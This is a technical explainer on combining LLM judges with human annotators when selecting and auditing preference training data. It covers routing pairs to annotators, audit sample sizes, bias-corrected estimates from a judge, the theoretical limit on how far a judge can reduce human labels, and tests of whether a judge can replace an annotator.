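Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) present HyPER, a router that sends some comparisons to people and the rest to a language model. It predicts how well a reward model trained on each mix of human and machine labels would perform, and uses the mix with the best prediction. They developed it with MultiPref, a preference dataset with several human labels for each pair.

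Sending a pair to a person may not settle which response is better, because people often disagree. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured human agreement on MultiPref at an alpha of only 0.28. Replacing one of three human labels with a verdict from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while using Llama 3.1 8B instead lowered it to 0.12. On data like this, a strong judge may be at least as consistent as another annotator, so a developer should test whether people agree on the hard pairs before paying for thousands of labels.

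Some pairs are hard to judge because the candidates are almost equally good. These aren't worth annotating, since training on either candidate has about the same effect. Boubdir and colleagues ranked pairs by how much two models' outputs differed, using the probabilities the models assigned to their own text. Annotators declared up to 54% fewer ties among the top-ranked 20% of pairs than in a random sample. Candidates from a single model are more alike, but the same idea applies. Annotators should see pairs where the judge's verdict changes with the order of the candidates and the candidates differ in substance, such as two answers that give different dates.

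Sending only uncertain verdicts to human annotators misses the errors a judge makes with high confidence. If the judge rates a persuasive wrong answer as correct with high confidence, the pair never reaches an annotator, and only a random check of the selected data is likely to find the error.

### People audit the selected data

An audit should sample from the chosen answers rather than from all 8,000 candidates, because the judge's errors are more common there. People mark faults the developer has defined in advance, such as false claims or padding, without seeing the judge's scores.

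The number of answers to read depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a fault that affects a share p of a large dataset, a 95% margin of error of ±m requires

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a dataset of N examples, the developer can reduce this to n / (1 + (n − 1) / N). If about 10% of answers have the fault, the sample sizes are:

| Margin of error | Large dataset | 1,000 selected answers |
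|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 139 | 122 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 278 |
| ±2 points | 865 | 464 |

Sometimes developers only need to find out whether a serious fault is present. If a fault affects a share f of a large dataset, they have to read log(0.05) / log(1 − f) answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 59 answers for a fault in 5% of the data and 299 for one in 1%. If only 1,000 answers were selected, reading 258 is enough for the 1% fault. These figures hold only if the annotator recognizes the fault on sight, so subtle errors need a larger sample or a second reader.

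The audit can also show whether the judge did better than chance. Annotators compare the chosen answer with a random other candidate for the same prompt, without knowing which is which. Under the earlier normal model with eight candidates, the chosen answer is truly better 82% of the time with a good judge (a within-prompt correlation of 0.70) and 62% with a weak one (0.27). Annotators who are right 82% of the time would prefer the chosen answer in about 70% of comparisons for the good judge and 58% for the weak one. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing these rates from 50%, the developer needs about 47 comparisons for the good judge and 340 for the weak one. If an audit of 50 comparisons finds no clear advantage, the judge may still be better than chance.

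If the audit finds a common fault, the developer can add the audit's labels to the judging prompt as examples. The developer then has to select the data again and draw a new sample, since the old sample no longer represents the selected data.

### How much the judge can reduce the need for labels

It is risky for a developer to audit fewer answers by hand and rely on a judge's uncorrected pass rate for the rest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that raw estimates from a judge are generally biased and that correcting them requires human labels. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can overstate the share of good ones by 10 percentage points if all its errors are bad answers that it passes.

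The usual correction measures the judge's error on the labelled answers and removes it from the rest:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on labelled answers

Suppose the judge passes 96% of 800 unlabelled answers. On another 200 answers that people have labelled, the judge passes 94% and people pass 84%, a gap of 10 percentage points. Subtracting that gap from 96% gives a corrected estimate that people would pass 86% of the unlabelled answers.

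With unlimited judge scores and the best weighting of the two sources, this method reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones across all answers. Halving the labels takes a correlation of 0.71. The 0.47 that Landesberg measured for GPT-5 would only reduce 100 labels to 78.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Collecting more judge scores doesn't help, because they correlate too weakly with the labels.

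Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. The judge accepts 85 of those and rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so it is right 90% of the time. But only half of its 10 rejections are real errors, and its correlation with the truth is 0.44. Using it would reduce the number of human labels needed from 100 to about 80. As the model improves, a smaller share of the judge's rejections are real errors.

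The proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate must be unbiased. A weaker version covers judges that give graded scores. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when a strong model judged a much weaker one. A developer who uses a large model to check a small model's answers may therefore need fewer labels than the limit suggests.

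The limit applies to estimating an average, such as the share of selected answers that are correct, not to how well a judge can choose between two candidates. In the running example, an audit that needs 278 human labels without a judge would still need at least 139 with a judge no better than the model that wrote the answers.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

A developer who already pays annotators may want to replace some of them with a judge. High agreement with the majority doesn't settle the matter, because people also disagree with the majority. The alternative annotator test compares the judge with each annotator in turn:

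1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the judge.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining people and how well the person left out matches them.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
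4. Subtract a margin from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly larger than what remains.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

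Suppose that on 100 pairs the judge matches the other annotators better than the person left out 15 times, the person does better 20 times, and they tie 65 times. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.80 and the person's is 0.85. With the expert margin of 0.2, the judge has to beat 0.65, and the result is significant (p below 0.01). With the crowd-worker margin of 0.1, it has to beat 0.75, and the result is not significant (p of about 0.2). The same verdicts can therefore pass or fail depending on how expensive the annotators are.

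Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, which compares conversations and is the closest of the ten to selecting training data. That failure is weak evidence about current judges, partly because the models are old. Each MT-Bench item also had only about two annotators, so leaving one out usually meant comparing the judge with a single person.

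The test also requires the same people to label all the items, while preference datasets often use hundreds of annotators who label a few pairs each. AltRA-Test, the method that Omar and colleagues propose, removes that requirement:

1. Collect at least three human labels for each item, from any annotators.
2. Draw a random set of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each. Calculate their agreement, R_h.
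3. Replace one of the three labels on every item with the judge's and calculate the agreement again, R_m.
4. Calculate R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h). The last term allows disagreement to increase by up to 10%.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is positive in at least 95% of the repetitions.

If human agreement is 0.40, for example, the judge may lower it by at most 0.06.

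In simulations with known correct labels, a judge better than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while a worse one passed less than 5% of the time. On real data, judges that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110 to pass, though some needed more than 200. On one image dataset that also had independent correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

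Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard reasoning prompt. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt, but this gave every judge several chances to pass. A developer who tries several prompts should confirm the best one's result on new items.

Low human agreement makes the test unreliable. A judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below 0.2. For such data, the developer has to improve the guideline or choose clearer pairs before testing whether a judge can replace human annotators.

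A judge can also pass the test overall but fail it for a particular group of annotators. On DICES-350, where annotators rate the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with all annotators pooled. When the researchers ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Testing a group requires at least three labels per item from its members, so the developer has to plan for this when recruiting annotators.

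Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the annotators. Both tests show whether the judge can replace a typical annotator only on the kind of items tested, so for data selection those items should be pairs of candidates from the actual run, as in the audit before selection.
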